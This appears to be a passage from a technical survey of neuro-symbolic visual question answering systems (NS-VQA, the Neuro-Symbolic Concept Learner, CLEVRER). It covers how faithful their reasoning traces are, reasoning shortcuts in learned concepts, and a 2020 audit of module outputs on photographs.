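The *scene parser* fills in the table. A detector called Mask R-CNN outlines each object and labels it, for example, as "blue rubber cube", and the system discards detections that score below 0.9. A second network uses the outlined object and the whole picture to estimate the object's position. In the code that the group released as *Neural-Symbolic Visual Question Answering (NS-VQA)* (Yi, Wu and colleagues, 2018), this network also extracts the object's other attributes.

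The *question parser* is a program generator much like Johnson and colleagues' and does not receive the picture. Like theirs, it is trained first to reproduce annotated programs and then with REINFORCE on questions and answers alone.

The executor consists of 40 short functions, none of which has trainable parameters. Each returns a list of objects, a single object, an attribute value, a number, or a true/false value.

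In a conference talk, Yi and colleagues demonstrated the system on the question "How many cubes that are behind the cylinder are large?" Their scene has five objects. Leaving out one of the large cubes gives this table of four:

| Object | Size | Shape | Material | Colour | *x* | *y* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | small | cube | metal | purple | −0.45 | −1.10 |
| 2 | large | cube | metal | green | 3.83 | −0.04 |
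| 3 | large | cube | metal | green | −3.20 | 0.63 |
| 4 | small | cylinder | rubber | purple | 0.75 | 1.31 |

The program has seven steps.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| `scene` | objects 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| `filter_shape[cylinder]` | object 4, in a list |
| `unique` | object 4, by itself |
| `relate[behind]` | objects 1, 2, 3 |
| `filter_shape[cube]` | objects 1, 2, 3 |
| `filter_size[large]` | objects 2, 3 |
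| `count` | 2 |

Even the counting is visible, unlike in a TbD-net. If the detector had missed the cylinder, the second step would return an empty list, and a reader could see where the reasoning failed.

### Three programs for each kind of question

Yi and colleagues took one, two or three annotated programs from each of CLEVR's 90 question families. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs.

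| Annotated programs | Counting | Comparing numbers | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 64.5 | 53.7 | 74.4 |
| 180 | 85.0 | 83.4 | 89.5 |
| 270 | 99.7 | 99.9 | 99.8 |

Johnson and colleagues' system needed 9,000 programs to reach 88.6% accuracy. But with only 90 programs, NS-VQA did little better than chance at comparing numbers.

The 270 programs were only a small part of the training data. After learning to imitate them, the generator trained on all of CLEVR's roughly 700,000 training questions and their answers. It needed only 9,000 questions to reach 99.8% accuracy when all of them came with programs. The talk reports 91% accuracy with 1% of the questions and 99.7% with 10%.

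CLEVR doesn't include the object outlines needed to train the scene parser, so Yi and colleagues used CLEVR's software to render 4,000 new images labelled with the outline, attributes and position of every object. With three to ten objects per image, the set contains between 12,000 and 40,000 labelled objects.

In the published NeurIPS reviews of *Neural-Symbolic VQA* (2018), one reviewer asked why NS-VQA should produce better programs than Johnson and colleagues' system when both use the same kind of network. The most likely reason is that NS-VQA's reward is more reliable. Half-trained modules can give a wrong answer to a correct program, and in Vedantam and colleagues' tests such noise undid earlier learning. NS-VQA's executor always produces the right answer from a correct program and a correct table, so the generator never loses reward for a correct program because of a faulty module.

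### Exact from the table onwards

Given the table and the program, the displayed trace is the actual computation. Each function receives exactly the list the reader sees, and `filter_size[large]` can return only rows marked "large". The executor is therefore faithful by construction, and checking this doesn't require measuring attention.

The design also prevents the bypasses found in earlier systems. The scene parser never receives the question, so when a question mentions black dogs, the parser can't remove the white ones in advance. The table takes up less than 100 bytes, compared with the 20,000 or more that Yi and colleagues give for the feature maps in systems like Johnson and colleagues'. They present the smaller size as a way to save memory, but it also leaves much less room for information that a reader can't see.

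The one exception is when a function receives the wrong type of input, for example when `query_color` gets a list instead of a single object. The system then raises an error flag and picks a random answer of the type that the last function should return. A random colour is right one time in eight, and a random yes or no half the time. If a display omitted the flag, these guesses would look like the program's results.

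The bigger limitation is that `filter_shape[cube]` selects the objects labelled "cube" in the table, and the trace doesn't show why the detector gave them that label. *Towards Explainable Neural-Symbolic Visual Reasoning* (Bennetot, Laurent and colleagues, 2019) makes this point about any reasoner that works on features detected by a neural network. Such a reasoner can explain what follows from the features, "but not why it detected those features". Similarly, a reader can check the program against the question but can't see why the generator, an LSTM, chose it.

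### A shape column that depended on colour

In the CoGenT test, cubes and cylinders swap colours between Conditions A and B. The test shows how much can go wrong while the table of objects is being built. Yi and colleagues trained the question parser only on Condition A, starting from 500 programs, and varied how they trained the scene parser.

| Training of the scene parser | Accuracy on A | Accuracy on B |
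|---|---|---|
| Condition A | 99.8% | 63.9% |
| A, then 1,000 images from B | 64.9% | 98.9% |
| A, then images from both | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| A, with shape read from grey images | 99.6% | 98.4% |
| Ordinary CLEVR images | 99.8% | 99.7% |

The score of 63.9% is about ten points below those of Johnson and colleagues' system and the TbD-net. Yi and colleagues traced the failure to the attribute network, which had learned to tell shapes apart by colour. In Condition B, the network would tend to record a red cube as a cylinder, and every later step would treat the cube as a cylinder.

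The same fault caused no wrong entries in Condition A, and the traces looked perfect. Readers could have checked thousands of traces against the pictures without discovering that the shape column partly depended on colour. Only new combinations of shape and colour exposed the problem.

Recognising shape from greyscale images fixed the problem without any data from B, but only because the researchers already knew that colour was the cause. The last row of the table is the best evidence for separating perception from reasoning. Once the scene parser had learned from unbiased images, a question parser trained only on A worked almost perfectly on B.

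### Right answers from wrong parts

A correct answer can come from an incorrect table or program. In the four-object scene, suppose the detector labels object 1, the small purple cube, as a sphere. `filter_shape[cube]` then returns objects 2 and 3 instead of 1, 2 and 3, but the next step would have removed object 1 anyway, so the answer is still 2.

Now suppose the table is right but the generator leaves out "behind the cylinder" and writes

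`count(filter_size[large](filter_shape[cube](scene)))`

The answer is again 2, because both large cubes happen to be behind the cylinder. This program would fail only in a scene with a large cube in front of the cylinder.

Yi and colleagues measured the second kind of error indirectly, by checking how often the generator's program matched the annotated one. When the generator was trained on 500 annotated programs, 88% of its programs matched, and with 9,000 nearly all did. In their comparison, Johnson and colleagues' generator was also trained on 9,000, but only about half of its programs matched. One of them, for a question about yellow and cyan objects, had more than 25 steps and included searches for small and brown things, which were not in the question. It gave the same answer, "no", as NS-VQA's much shorter program.

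NS-VQA already answered 99.8% of questions correctly with 270 programs. If the 88% refers to a fully trained generator, about 12% of its programs differed from the annotation, and nearly all of them still gave the right answer. Most were probably harmless variations, since programs with a different meaning would have caused far more wrong answers.

The paper's own example of a "spurious" program is harmless too. To find the colour of the thing in front of the brown thing, the generator's program correctly finds that object, then intersects the result with the list of all objects, which never changes it. Matching the annotation is therefore too strict a test of a program, and checking one answer is too lenient, but because the executor is exact, researchers could run the generated and annotated programs on many random tables and compare the answers.

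The paper does not report the accuracy of the table's entries, which would have measured the first kind of error and been easy to calculate from CLEVR's annotations.

### Human questions and Minecraft animals

On the human-written questions of CLEVR-Humans, NS-VQA's advantage depended on how many CLEVR programs the two systems started from.

| Annotated programs | NS-VQA | Johnson and colleagues |
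|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60.2% | 38.7% |
| 500 | 67.8% | 49.2% |
| 1,000 | 67.8% | 63.4% |
| 18,000 | 67.0% | 66.6% |

With 18,000 programs, the exact executor and the trained modules scored almost the same. The images come from CLEVR, so the scene parser is unlikely to be the main reason NS-VQA's accuracy fell from 99.8% to about 67%. More likely, the generator mistranslated many questions, or the 40 functions couldn't express them. The generator is still a trained network and can fail on question forms missing from its training, which the 2019 test CLOSURE examines.

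Yi and colleagues also applied the design to 10,000 scenes from the video game Minecraft, each with three to six objects of 12 kinds. Accuracy was 71.1% with 50 annotated programs and 87.3% with 500. Most wrong answers came from objects largely hidden behind others. The architecture stayed the same, but the table needed a column for the direction each object faces, and the program language needed new functions such as `filter_animal` and `query_direction`.

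### Who supplied the vocabulary

NS-VQA's exactness therefore requires people to decide in advance which attributes exist, label them in thousands of images and write a function for every operation. The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner of Mao and colleagues later removed the need for attribute labels by learning concepts from answers.

Yi and colleagues defend this trade-off by arguing that the system needs few annotated programs, handles long programs without accumulating errors and lets people diagnose each step. They answer the old complaint that symbolic systems are brittle by saying that theirs *learns* to translate pictures and sentences into symbols. One of the NeurIPS reviewers thought labels for objects should be easier to obtain than annotated programs. But Yi and colleagues concede that building symbolic descriptions for truly new situations remains a challenge.

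The main objection to NS-VQA is that CLEVR's generator supplied its vocabulary. NS-VQA's table has the same columns as the generator's own list of objects, its functions perform the same operations, and its labelled images came from the same software. Johnson and colleagues had pointed out in the CLEVR paper that the true list of objects could give a system "perfect sight". NS-VQA reconstructs that list from the image and repeats the generator's calculation. Its 99.8% accuracy shows that the reconstruction works well in a closed world, but not that anyone could write an equally complete table for a photograph.

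Later tests support both sides. *Super-CLEVR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) replaced CLEVR's shapes with vehicles and changed one feature of the data at a time between training and test. When the amount of unnecessary detail in the questions changed, NS-VQA lost 1.7% of its accuracy and mDETR, a pretrained end-to-end network, lost 19%. When the objects became visually simpler or more complex, NS-VQA lost 17.5% and mDETR 9.8%.

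Part of the weakness comes from the table's all-or-nothing entries. If the scene parser assigns an object a 55% probability of being a cube and a 45% probability of being a cylinder, the table records only "cube". Li and colleagues kept these probabilities and multiplied them along the program, which raised accuracy on their standard test from 92.8% to 95.8%. On GQA, a dataset of multi-step questions about photographs, the same change raised NS-VQA's score only from 39.6% to 39.7%, against 61.7% for mDETR.

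### Colliding objects on video

*CLEVRER* (Yi, Gan and colleagues, 2019) extended the design to five-second videos of CLEVR-like objects colliding. Its system, NS-DR, adds a learned model of motion that predicts what will happen next or what would have happened without a particular object. The executor is again ordinary code. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly. All but the descriptive questions are multiple-choice, and a system must judge every option correctly to get credit.

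| Type of question | TbD-net, adapted to video | MAC, with object labels | NS-DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | 79.5 | 86.4 | 88.1 |
| Explanatory | 3.8 | 22.3 | 79.6 |
| Predictive | 6.5 | 42.9 | 68.7 |
| Counterfactual | 4.4 | 25.1 | 42.2 |

NS-DR did much better than the other two on questions about causes. Its executor is equally exact for every type of question, yet accuracy fell to 42.2% on counterfactual ones. Yi and colleagues attribute this to the motion model, which becomes unreliable over longer periods. The executor then runs the program correctly on predicted collisions that would never have happened, and the trace looks as orderly as it does for a right answer. Yi and colleagues also acknowledge that outlines, attribute labels and programs are hard to obtain outside simulated worlds.

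Ding, Hill and colleagues (2020), in *Attention over learned object embeddings enables complex visual reasoning*, object that NS-DR's executor has the logic of CLEVRER built in. To use it on CATER, a dataset about tracking hidden objects, someone would have to replace the rules for collisions with rules for objects that cover one another. Their end-to-end network needed no such changes. It learned CLEVRER from answers, without attribute labels or programs, and scored 75.6% on the counterfactual questions.

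## The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner: concepts learned from answers, 2019

NS-VQA needed training on thousands of images with labels for every object's size, shape, material and colour before it could fill in its table of objects. In 2019, Jiayuan Mao, Chuang Gan, Pushmeet Kohli, Joshua Tenenbaum and Jiajun Wu presented the Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner (NS-CL), which needs neither these labels nor annotated programs. It still runs hand-written operations over separate objects, but it learns what "red" and "cube" look like from questions and answers.

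NS-VQA used labels to train its colour column to hold colours. But in NS-CL, as in the module networks, a concept called "red" only has to produce correct answers, so someone has to check whether it picks out red things.

### How an object vector becomes "red"

A detector first finds the objects. Mao and colleagues trained it on 4,000 CLEVR images with a box around each object, so NS-CL gets help finding objects but not describing them. An image network then turns object *i* into a vector *o*ᵢ, which combines features of the object's region with features of the whole picture. The system needs the whole-picture features to judge relative properties such as size.

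Each attribute, such as colour, is a learned projection *u* that maps the object's vector into a separate space. Each concept, such as red, is a learned vector *v* in that space, and the system compares the two:

Pr[object *i* is red] = σ((⟨*u*(*o*ᵢ), *v*⟩ − γ) / τ)

The angle brackets stand for cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The constants γ and τ shift and scale the similarity, and the sigmoid σ turns it into a probability. The full formula also gives each concept a set of weights *b*ₐ, which represent the attribute *a* it belongs to:

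Pr[object *i* is red] = σ(Σₐ *b*ₐ(⟨*u*ₐ(*o*ᵢ), *v*⟩ − γ) / τ)

If all of red's weight is on colour, this reduces to the first formula. The system tests whether two objects have the same colour by comparing their colour projections. For a relation such as "left", it joins the two objects' vectors and classifies the pair.

### Counting with probabilities

An object is either in an NS-VQA list or not, so gradients can't pass through the lists. NS-CL replaces each list with a mask *m* that holds one probability per object. The table gives the soft version of five operations, where *m*′ is the output mask.

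| Operation | Soft version |
|---|---|
| `filter[red]` | *m*′ᵢ = min(*m*ᵢ, Pr[*i* is red]) |
| `relate[left]` | *m*′ᵢ = Σⱼ *m*ⱼ · Pr[*i* is left of *j*] |
| `exist` | the largest *m*ᵢ |
| `count` | Σᵢ *m*ᵢ |
| `query[color]` | Pr["red"] = Σᵢ *m*ᵢ · Pr[*i* is red] / Σ꜀ Pr[*i* is *c*] |

In the last row, *c* runs over all the colours. `relate` and `query` take a single object as input, so a softmax first rescales the mask's values to add up to 1.

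Suppose a picture shows a red cube, a red cylinder and a blue cube, and the question is "How many red cubes are there?" The similarities below are invented, with γ = 0.5 and τ = 0.1.

| | Red cube | Red cylinder | Blue cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to "red" | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Probability of red | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.05 |
| Similarity to "cube" | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Probability of cube | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.95 |
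| Mask after `filter[red]` | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.05 |
| Mask after `filter[cube]` | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

The last mask sums to 1.02, which rounds to the correct answer, 1. Because `filter` takes a minimum, it can remove objects from a mask but not add them. These probabilities are the program's only information about the picture, and a reader can check each one. In practice NS-CL merges neighbouring filters, so its display shows "red cube" as one step.

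The same picture also shows how an answer trains a concept. For "How many red things are there?", the mask after `filter[red]` adds up to 1.88 and the correct answer is 2, so training raises the total. The sigmoid is steeper at 0.88 than at 0.95 or 0.05, so most of the increase goes to the red cylinder. But the blue cube's probability of being red also rises a little, because the answer "2" doesn't identify which object the count missed, and other pictures have to correct that error.

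### Learning programs and concepts together

NS-CL's program generator, which the paper calls a semantic parser, is trained with REINFORCE, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The visual concepts are trained with ordinary gradients through the soft operations. As in Johnson and colleagues' system, errors in either part disrupt the training of the other.

Hand-written rules simplify the generator's task by picking out the concept words in a question from a known list. The generator receives only each word's type, such as "object concept" or "attribute", and its position. It therefore treats "red" and "blue" the same way, which also lets it handle a new colour word. It can't compensate for a mistake in the visual concepts by, say, using the vector for "blue" whenever a question mentions red.

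When the concepts are good enough, Mao and colleagues freeze them and replace random sampling with a search. The system runs every possible program for a question and keeps the set *Q* of those that give the right answer. Some of these are right by luck. If a red object happens to stand to the left of both a sphere and a cube, a program that looks to the left of the cube will find it even when the question mentions the sphere. The training loss therefore weights each program *p* by its current probability:

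loss = Σ Pr[*p*] · (−log Pr[*p*]), summed over the programs in *Q*

with the first Pr[*p*] held fixed when computing gradients. A lucky program fails in other scenes, loses probability and so gets less and less weight.

When the researchers ran the finished generator's programs on the true lists of objects, more than 99.9% gave the right answer. Unlike the exact matching used for NS-VQA, this test accepts equivalent programs.

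### Easy questions first

Training on CLEVR's full questions from the start doesn't work, so the model follows a curriculum. The first lesson uses scenes with three objects and asks about single objects or groups, such as "What is the shape of the red object?" The second adds relations, with the object concepts frozen, and the third uses all of CLEVR's questions. The scenes grow to ten objects over the course of training.

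The visual part stays close to random guessing if training starts with scenes of every size, even with only the easiest questions. Joint training doesn't converge if programs of every length are included from the start. A likely reason is that the answer to a simple question about three objects has few possible explanations, so even a poor set of concepts gets a useful correction.

The curriculum uses more information than questions and answers alone. Mao and colleagues sorted the questions by the depth of their correct programs. NS-CL never trains on those programs, but without them researchers would need another way to decide which questions are easy. Mao and colleagues also generated extra questions, including a new kind that tests a relation on its own by counting the objects to the left of something.

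### Accuracy and reuse

NS-CL reached 98.9% on CLEVR after training on 5,000 images with 20 questions each, and 99.2% after training on the full set. MAC, an end-to-end network, fell from 98.9% with all the training images to 67.3% with 10% of them, and TbD-net fell further. When MAC was also given the outlines of the objects, its score with 10% of the images rose only to 68.4%. Mao and colleagues attribute NS-CL's advantage to its fixed operations, which it doesn't have to learn.

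"The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner" also tested the concepts directly by comparing each object's predicted properties with CLEVR's annotations, and about 99% were correct. Accuracy was lower for spatial relations, which the paper attributes to the lack of questions that ask directly about them. On counting questions about single concepts, NS-CL scored 98.7%, and its weakest attribute was shape, at 98.1%.

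The learned concepts also stayed accurate in the test with larger scenes and longer programs, where the TbD-net had dropped to 91.9%. NS-CL scored 98.9% on scenes and questions like those in training and 98.8% on scenes and programs of any size. The program generator was already trained, and the researchers left out questions that count more than six objects, so the test mainly measured the concepts and operations.

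To test whether NS-CL could learn a new colour, the researchers removed every purple object from training and then supplied 100 images that contained one. NS-CL reached 93.9% on questions about such images, 4.6 points above Johnson and colleagues' system and 6.1 above the TbD-net. The concepts also transferred to another task, deciding whether a caption such as "There is a box right of a cylinder" fits an image. Without further visual training, NS-CL scored 97.0%, compared with 68.9% for a standard network.

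On the Minecraft scenes, NS-CL scored 93.3% and NS-VQA 87.7%, although only NS-VQA received labels for the objects. The blocks and animals often hide one another, so the detector placed some boxes badly. As a result, NS-VQA learned from some labels attached to the wrong part of the picture, while NS-CL avoided this source of error by learning from answers.

### The dish and the cake

Mao and colleagues tested NS-CL on VQS, a set of questions about photographs in which people have marked the regions needed for the answer. They replaced the learned program generator with a grammatical parser like the one in the 2016 module networks. The systems chose among 18 possible answers. NS-CL no longer had the large advantage it had shown on CLEVR, and did about as well as two end-to-end baselines, a simple network that scores each possible answer and a version of MAC.

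The published traces include a correct answer based on the wrong object, a dish where the question was about a cake. The error is obvious from the trace but can't be seen from the answer alone. But the researchers present the concepts learned from photographs only through sample pictures, with no measurement equivalent to the 99% on CLEVR. In a 2020 audit, Subramanian and colleagues measured similar errors in module networks.

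### Two colours swapped

The mistake about the dish affects one picture. A system can also have the wrong meaning for a concept throughout training and still answer every question correctly. Researchers call this a *reasoning shortcut*. In an invented example, every training question is "How many things are red or blue?", and one picture shows a red cube, a blue sphere and a green cylinder.

| Step | Correct concepts | "Red" and "blue" swapped |
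|---|---|---|
| `filter[red]` | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| `filter[blue]` | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| `union` | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| `count` | 2 | 2 |

The swapped system is right about every possible picture, so more pictures won't reveal the swap, but a different question will. If a picture has two red things and one blue, the system answers "How many things are red?" with 1 instead of 2.

Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) review this problem in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* and give an example from driving. A car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A system that confuses the two will still stop every time, but it will explain that it stopped for a red light when a pedestrian was crossing. If engineers then reuse its concepts in an ambulance that is allowed to pass red lights in an emergency, the ambulance could fail to stop for pedestrians.

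The formal work began in 2023. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (2023) shows that answers alone can't identify the correct concepts in general, and *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) defines shortcuts as unintended optima of training. Better optimization can't remove them, because a system that has learned a shortcut already has the best possible score. Soft operations like NS-CL's don't remove them either, because softening the logic usually preserves the solutions that get every answer right, including the unintended ones (*Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning*, 2023).

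### When answers pin concepts down

Counting can show whether a task allows shortcuts, which are misreadings of the concepts that still give the right answers in training. Let *g* be the true concepts in a picture, β(*g*) the answer they imply, and α a reading that replaces *g* with α(*g*). The number of shortcuts is the number of readings α for which β(α(*g*)) = β(*g*) for every combination *g* in the training data, minus one for the correct reading.

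Marconato and colleagues work through a case with two handwritten bits, where the answer is whether they differ. There are 4⁴ = 256 ways to map the four possible pairs to pairs of bits, and 16 of them always give the right answer. One of those reads the bits correctly, and the other 15 are shortcuts. If the system must read each bit separately with the same network, only one shortcut remains, which reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0. Asking for the sum of the bits instead removes that one too.

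The example shows why the choice of questions and the separate treatment of objects matter. The range of combinations in training also matters, because a combination that never appears can't rule out any misreading. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules, such as the one that makes red and blue interchangeable in "red or blue". Some shortcuts rearrange more than two concepts, so checking only for pairs that can swap can miss them.

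Adding more kinds of question usually helps, but the benefit is easy to overestimate. Marconato and colleagues consider a system that learns digits from two examples, a 4 and a 5 that add up to 9, and a 3 and a 2 that add up to 5. Contrary to their claim, also giving the products, 20 and 6, doesn't leave only the correct reading, because a system that reads 4 as 5 and 5 as 4 still gets both the sum and the product right. Asking which digit is larger would rule out this swap.

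A theorem in the review guarantees that a system learns correct concepts if it fits the training distribution perfectly, there are no shortcuts of the kind counted above, and its reasoning layer has a property called *extremality*. Roughly, this means that mixing two readings with different answers must leave the system less sure of its answer. NS-CL's soft count lacks this property, so the theorem doesn't cover NS-CL as it stands. If two objects each have a 0.5 probability of being red, the count is exactly 1, the same as for one object that is certainly red.

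Answers guarantee less when a system makes some errors, as real systems do. For a system that reads *k* objects separately with the same network, the review gives a bound under which the concept error can grow like the answer error to the power 1/*k*. The bound requires that, for any two concepts, a picture full of one has a different answer from a picture full of the other. Leaving out constants, an answer error of 1% allows a concept error of about 10% with two objects, since √0.01 = 0.1. With ten objects, it allows 63%, which guarantees little. A system can therefore be accurate on crowded scenes with much worse concepts, so it's important to measure the concepts themselves.

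A few labelled examples can show which reading of a concept is correct when the answers alone do not. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) does this with one labelled image per digit. In the review's comparison of remedies, only direct concept labels and small sets of labelled examples are reported to prevent every shortcut on CLEVR, but most of the other remedies have no results there.

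Without labels, researchers can train several copies of a system and compare their concepts. If the copies answer equally well but classify different objects as red, training on answers wasn't enough to determine the concept "red". Agreement is weaker evidence, because all the copies could have learned the same shortcut. The tool countrss, part of the benchmark collection rsbench, estimates the number of shortcuts in a task before anyone trains a system on it.

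### Does "red" mean red on CLEVR?

On ordinary CLEVR scenes it almost certainly does. The 99% accuracy in classifying objects is direct evidence, since a system that had swapped two colours would get both wrong. CLEVR's questions should also produce this result. The answer to "What color is the cube?" is a colour word, so once the system can find the cube, the answer works as a label for that object.

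Even counting questions would be enough if the programs were right and the system judged each object by itself. CLEVR's sizes, shapes, materials and colours combine into 96 kinds of object. Let *f*(*t*) be the probability of "red" that the system gives to kind *t*, and *n*ₜ the number of such objects in a scene. Correct counts require

Σₜ *n*ₜ *f*(*t*) = the number of red objects

in every scene. If two scenes differ only by one extra object of kind *t*, subtracting one equation from the other leaves *f*(*t*) = 1 when that kind is red and 0 when it isn't. This rules out the half-red objects too. Real training sets needn't contain such neat pairs, because thousands of varied scenes supply far more equations than there are unknowns. The argument is only approximate for NS-CL, whose object vectors also include features of the whole picture.

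The guarantee from these equations covers only the kinds of object that appear in training. In Condition A of CoGenT, cubes and cylinders each come in only four colours, so 32 of the 96 kinds never appear. No training answer constrains *f* for a red cube, for example. Mao and colleagues found that NS-CL, when trained directly on Condition A, classified shapes partly by their colour and did poorly on Condition B. The TbD-net's cube module and NS-VQA's shape column had the same fault. NS-CL scored 98.8% on A and 98.9% on B only when the attribute projections were already trained and stayed fixed. The projections must have learned to separate shape from colour before that experiment, because training on Condition A alone didn't teach them to.

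Photographs offer much less protection because people's questions about them cover combinations of objects and properties unevenly. The measured 99% therefore supports NS-CL's concepts on CLEVR but not on VQS.

### Concepts for video and robots

*Building Intelligent Agents with Neuro-Symbolic Concepts* (Mao, Tenenbaum and Wu, 2025) extends the design to video, three-dimensional scenes and robots. It defines a concept as a combination of parameters, a program and neural networks. The concept "orange" takes an object *x*, runs `filter(x, ORANGE)`, and stores a learned vector called `ORANGE`. Concepts can combine into larger ones, such as "orange cylinder". A later system learns a new visual concept from one or a few examples together with sentences that relate it to known concepts.

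The overview repeats that NS-CL reached 98.9% with a tenth of the data, but gives its lead over other systems as 14%. In the 2019 results, NS-CL led the best of those systems by about 30 points, so the 14% figure is probably a mistake.

Even with the new definition, whether the vector `ORANGE` picks out orange things depends on the training data, and a mistake can now affect actions as well as answers. The action `put-left-of(x, y)` includes a program for moving the robot, and its expected result is that `left-of(x, y)` becomes true. If `left-of` has the wrong meaning, the robot could put an object in the wrong place and the action would still pass the robot's own check.

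## An audit of module outputs on photographs, 2020

By 2019, researchers had measured the steps of several systems on computer-generated scenes, where the correct output of every step is known. For photographs, they had mostly published sample pictures of the steps' outputs. In 2020, Subramanian and colleagues tested module networks on photographs systematically. Experts drew the boxes that every step should have selected in 536 examples, and the team compared these with the boxes that trained modules selected.

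The networks received the correct program for every example, but most modules did not do what their names describe. The module network with the least faithful modules was the most accurate.

### Two photographs and a sentence

The audit uses NLVR2, a dataset in which a system has to judge whether a sentence is true of two photographs. One sentence is "All the dogs are black", and its program is

`equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs])))`

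Crowd workers had already split many NLVR2 sentences into steps for another dataset, Break. Subramanian and colleagues automatically converted these steps into 26,311 programs for training and 5,772 for development, which specify the words each module should use. Because the networks trained and ran on these programs, any faulty step had to come from the modules, not from a program generator.

The modules work on vectors from LXMERT, a large pretrained network that processes the sentence and the photographs together. A detector proposes 36 boxes in each photograph, and each module that locates objects gives every box a probability. `find[dogs]` should give high probabilities to boxes around dogs. `filter[black]` multiplies the incoming probabilities by its own scores. `relocate` moves from one object to another, for example from a dog to its tongue, and `with-relation` keeps objects that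 have a particular relation to others.

`count` turns the box probabilities into a probability for each possible number, and `equal` adds up the chances that two counts agree:

Pr[equal] = Σₖ Pr[first count = *k*] · Pr[second count = *k*]

The comparison modules have no weights to train. Training therefore shapes only `find`, `filter`, `with-relation`, `relocate` and, in some versions, `count`.

### "All the dogs are black"

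Suppose the photographs show one black dog and one white dog, which makes the sentence false. In the masks below, the black dog comes first. The second column of results shows what would happen if `find[dogs]` selected only black dogs.

| Step | Correct modules | `find` does the filtering | `find` and `filter` both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| `find[dogs]` | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| `count` | 2 | 1 | 1 |
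| `filter[black]` | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| `count` | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| `equal` | false | true | false |

Subramanian and colleagues attribute the missed dog in their example to such a collapse of `find` and `filter` into one module. But a complete collapse would make the two counts equal and the answer "true". Their network correctly answered "false", so something else must have contributed. They also report that `filter` gave no meaningful output here. The last column shows how a second error could restore the right answer.

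Sentences with "all" therefore discourage `find` from doing the work of `filter`, unlike questions that only count the black dogs.

### Matching boxes

Module-wise faithfulness is how well a module's output matches its name. To measure it, Subramanian and colleagues needed a rule for comparing the detector's boxes with the hand-drawn ones, because the two rarely line up exactly.

The matching rule divides the area that two boxes share by the total area they cover, and accepts the pair if the result exceeds 0.5. If two boxes are each 10 units wide and 10 high, and one sits 3 units to the right of the other, they share 70 square units out of 130, which gives an overlap of 0.54 and a match. With a 4-unit shift, the overlap is 60/140, or 0.43, and the match fails.

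A module selects a box by giving it a probability above 0.5. Precision and recall then work as they did for the TbD-net, with boxes in place of attended regions. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose experts drew boxes around two dogs, and `find[dogs]` selects two boxes on one dog and two on a sofa. Two of the four selected boxes match, so precision is 0.5. One of the two dogs has a match, so recall and F1 are also 0.5.

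A module that always selected the right proposals would have a precision of 1 but a recall of 0.84, because the detector sometimes proposes no box that fits an object. Its average F1 would be 0.89, which is the upper bound for every network in the audit.

### The most accurate network had the worst modules

The table gives each network's accuracy on NLVR2 and the average scores of its modules. Three versions differ in how `count` works, and the next three add one or both remedies to the graph-count version.

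| Network | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LXMERT, no modules | 71.7% | none | none | none |
| Layer-count | 71.2% | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.11 |
| Sum-count | 68.4% | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Graph-count | 69.6% | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| Graph-count, words without context | 67.3% | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| Graph-count, pretraining on boxes | 69.6% | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Graph-count, both remedies | 68.7% | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.47 |

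Subramanian and colleagues calculated F1 for each example and then averaged the results, so the average F1 can be much lower than the average precision and recall in the same row. With layer-count, precision and recall both average 0.39, but F1 averages only 0.11. The layer-count modules must often have selected either far too many boxes or far too few. When the researchers pooled all the examples, only about 7% of the boxes these modules selected were right.

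Choosing by accuracy would favour the network with the worse steps, as it would with the first two versions of the TbD-net. Layer-count's accuracy is only half a point below LXMERT's.

### A count module with access to the picture

The `count` module is almost always near the top of the program, and even `exist` works by checking for a count of at least one. The training signal from the correct answer therefore reaches `find` and `filter` only through `count`, so the design of `count` affects what those two modules learn.

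Layer-count follows the design in End-to-End Module Networks. If *p*ᵢ is the probability of box *i* and *v*ᵢ its image vector, it computes

count = FF₁(LayerNorm(FF₂(Σᵢ *p*ᵢ*v*ᵢ)))

where FF₁ and FF₂ are small trained networks and LayerNorm rescales the numbers between them. The image vectors come from LXMERT, which has already mixed them with the sentence. `count` can therefore work out how many dogs there are even when `find` has barely distinguished dogs from anything else. This explains the correct count of three, mentioned earlier, that followed a meaningless `find` step.

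Sum-count removes the image vectors and adds up the probabilities, as NS-CL does, so an error in the count directly corrects the modules below it. But the sum counts a dog twice if two overlapping boxes both select it. Small probabilities can also inflate the count. Twenty boxes at 5% each add up to 20 × 0.05 = 1, so the module outputs a count of one although no box is likely to contain the object.

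Graph-count fixes both problems with fewer than 300 parameters. It treats the boxes as points in a graph and learns to merge those that overlap and ignore those with low probabilities. It has no access to the image vectors. Compared with sum-count, it recovered 1.2 points of accuracy and left F1 at 0.28.

### Words that carry the rest of the sentence

LXMERT also mixes information from the surrounding words into each word's vector, so in the phrase "red car", `find[car]` may search for red cars even though the program gives it only the word "car".

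Subramanian and colleagues show this with a sentence about llamas eating. `find[llamas]` selected none of the llamas in the photograph, presumably because the vector for "llamas" also encoded "eating" and no llama there was eating. If so, the module was right to select nothing, but a reader would conclude that the network couldn't recognize llamas.

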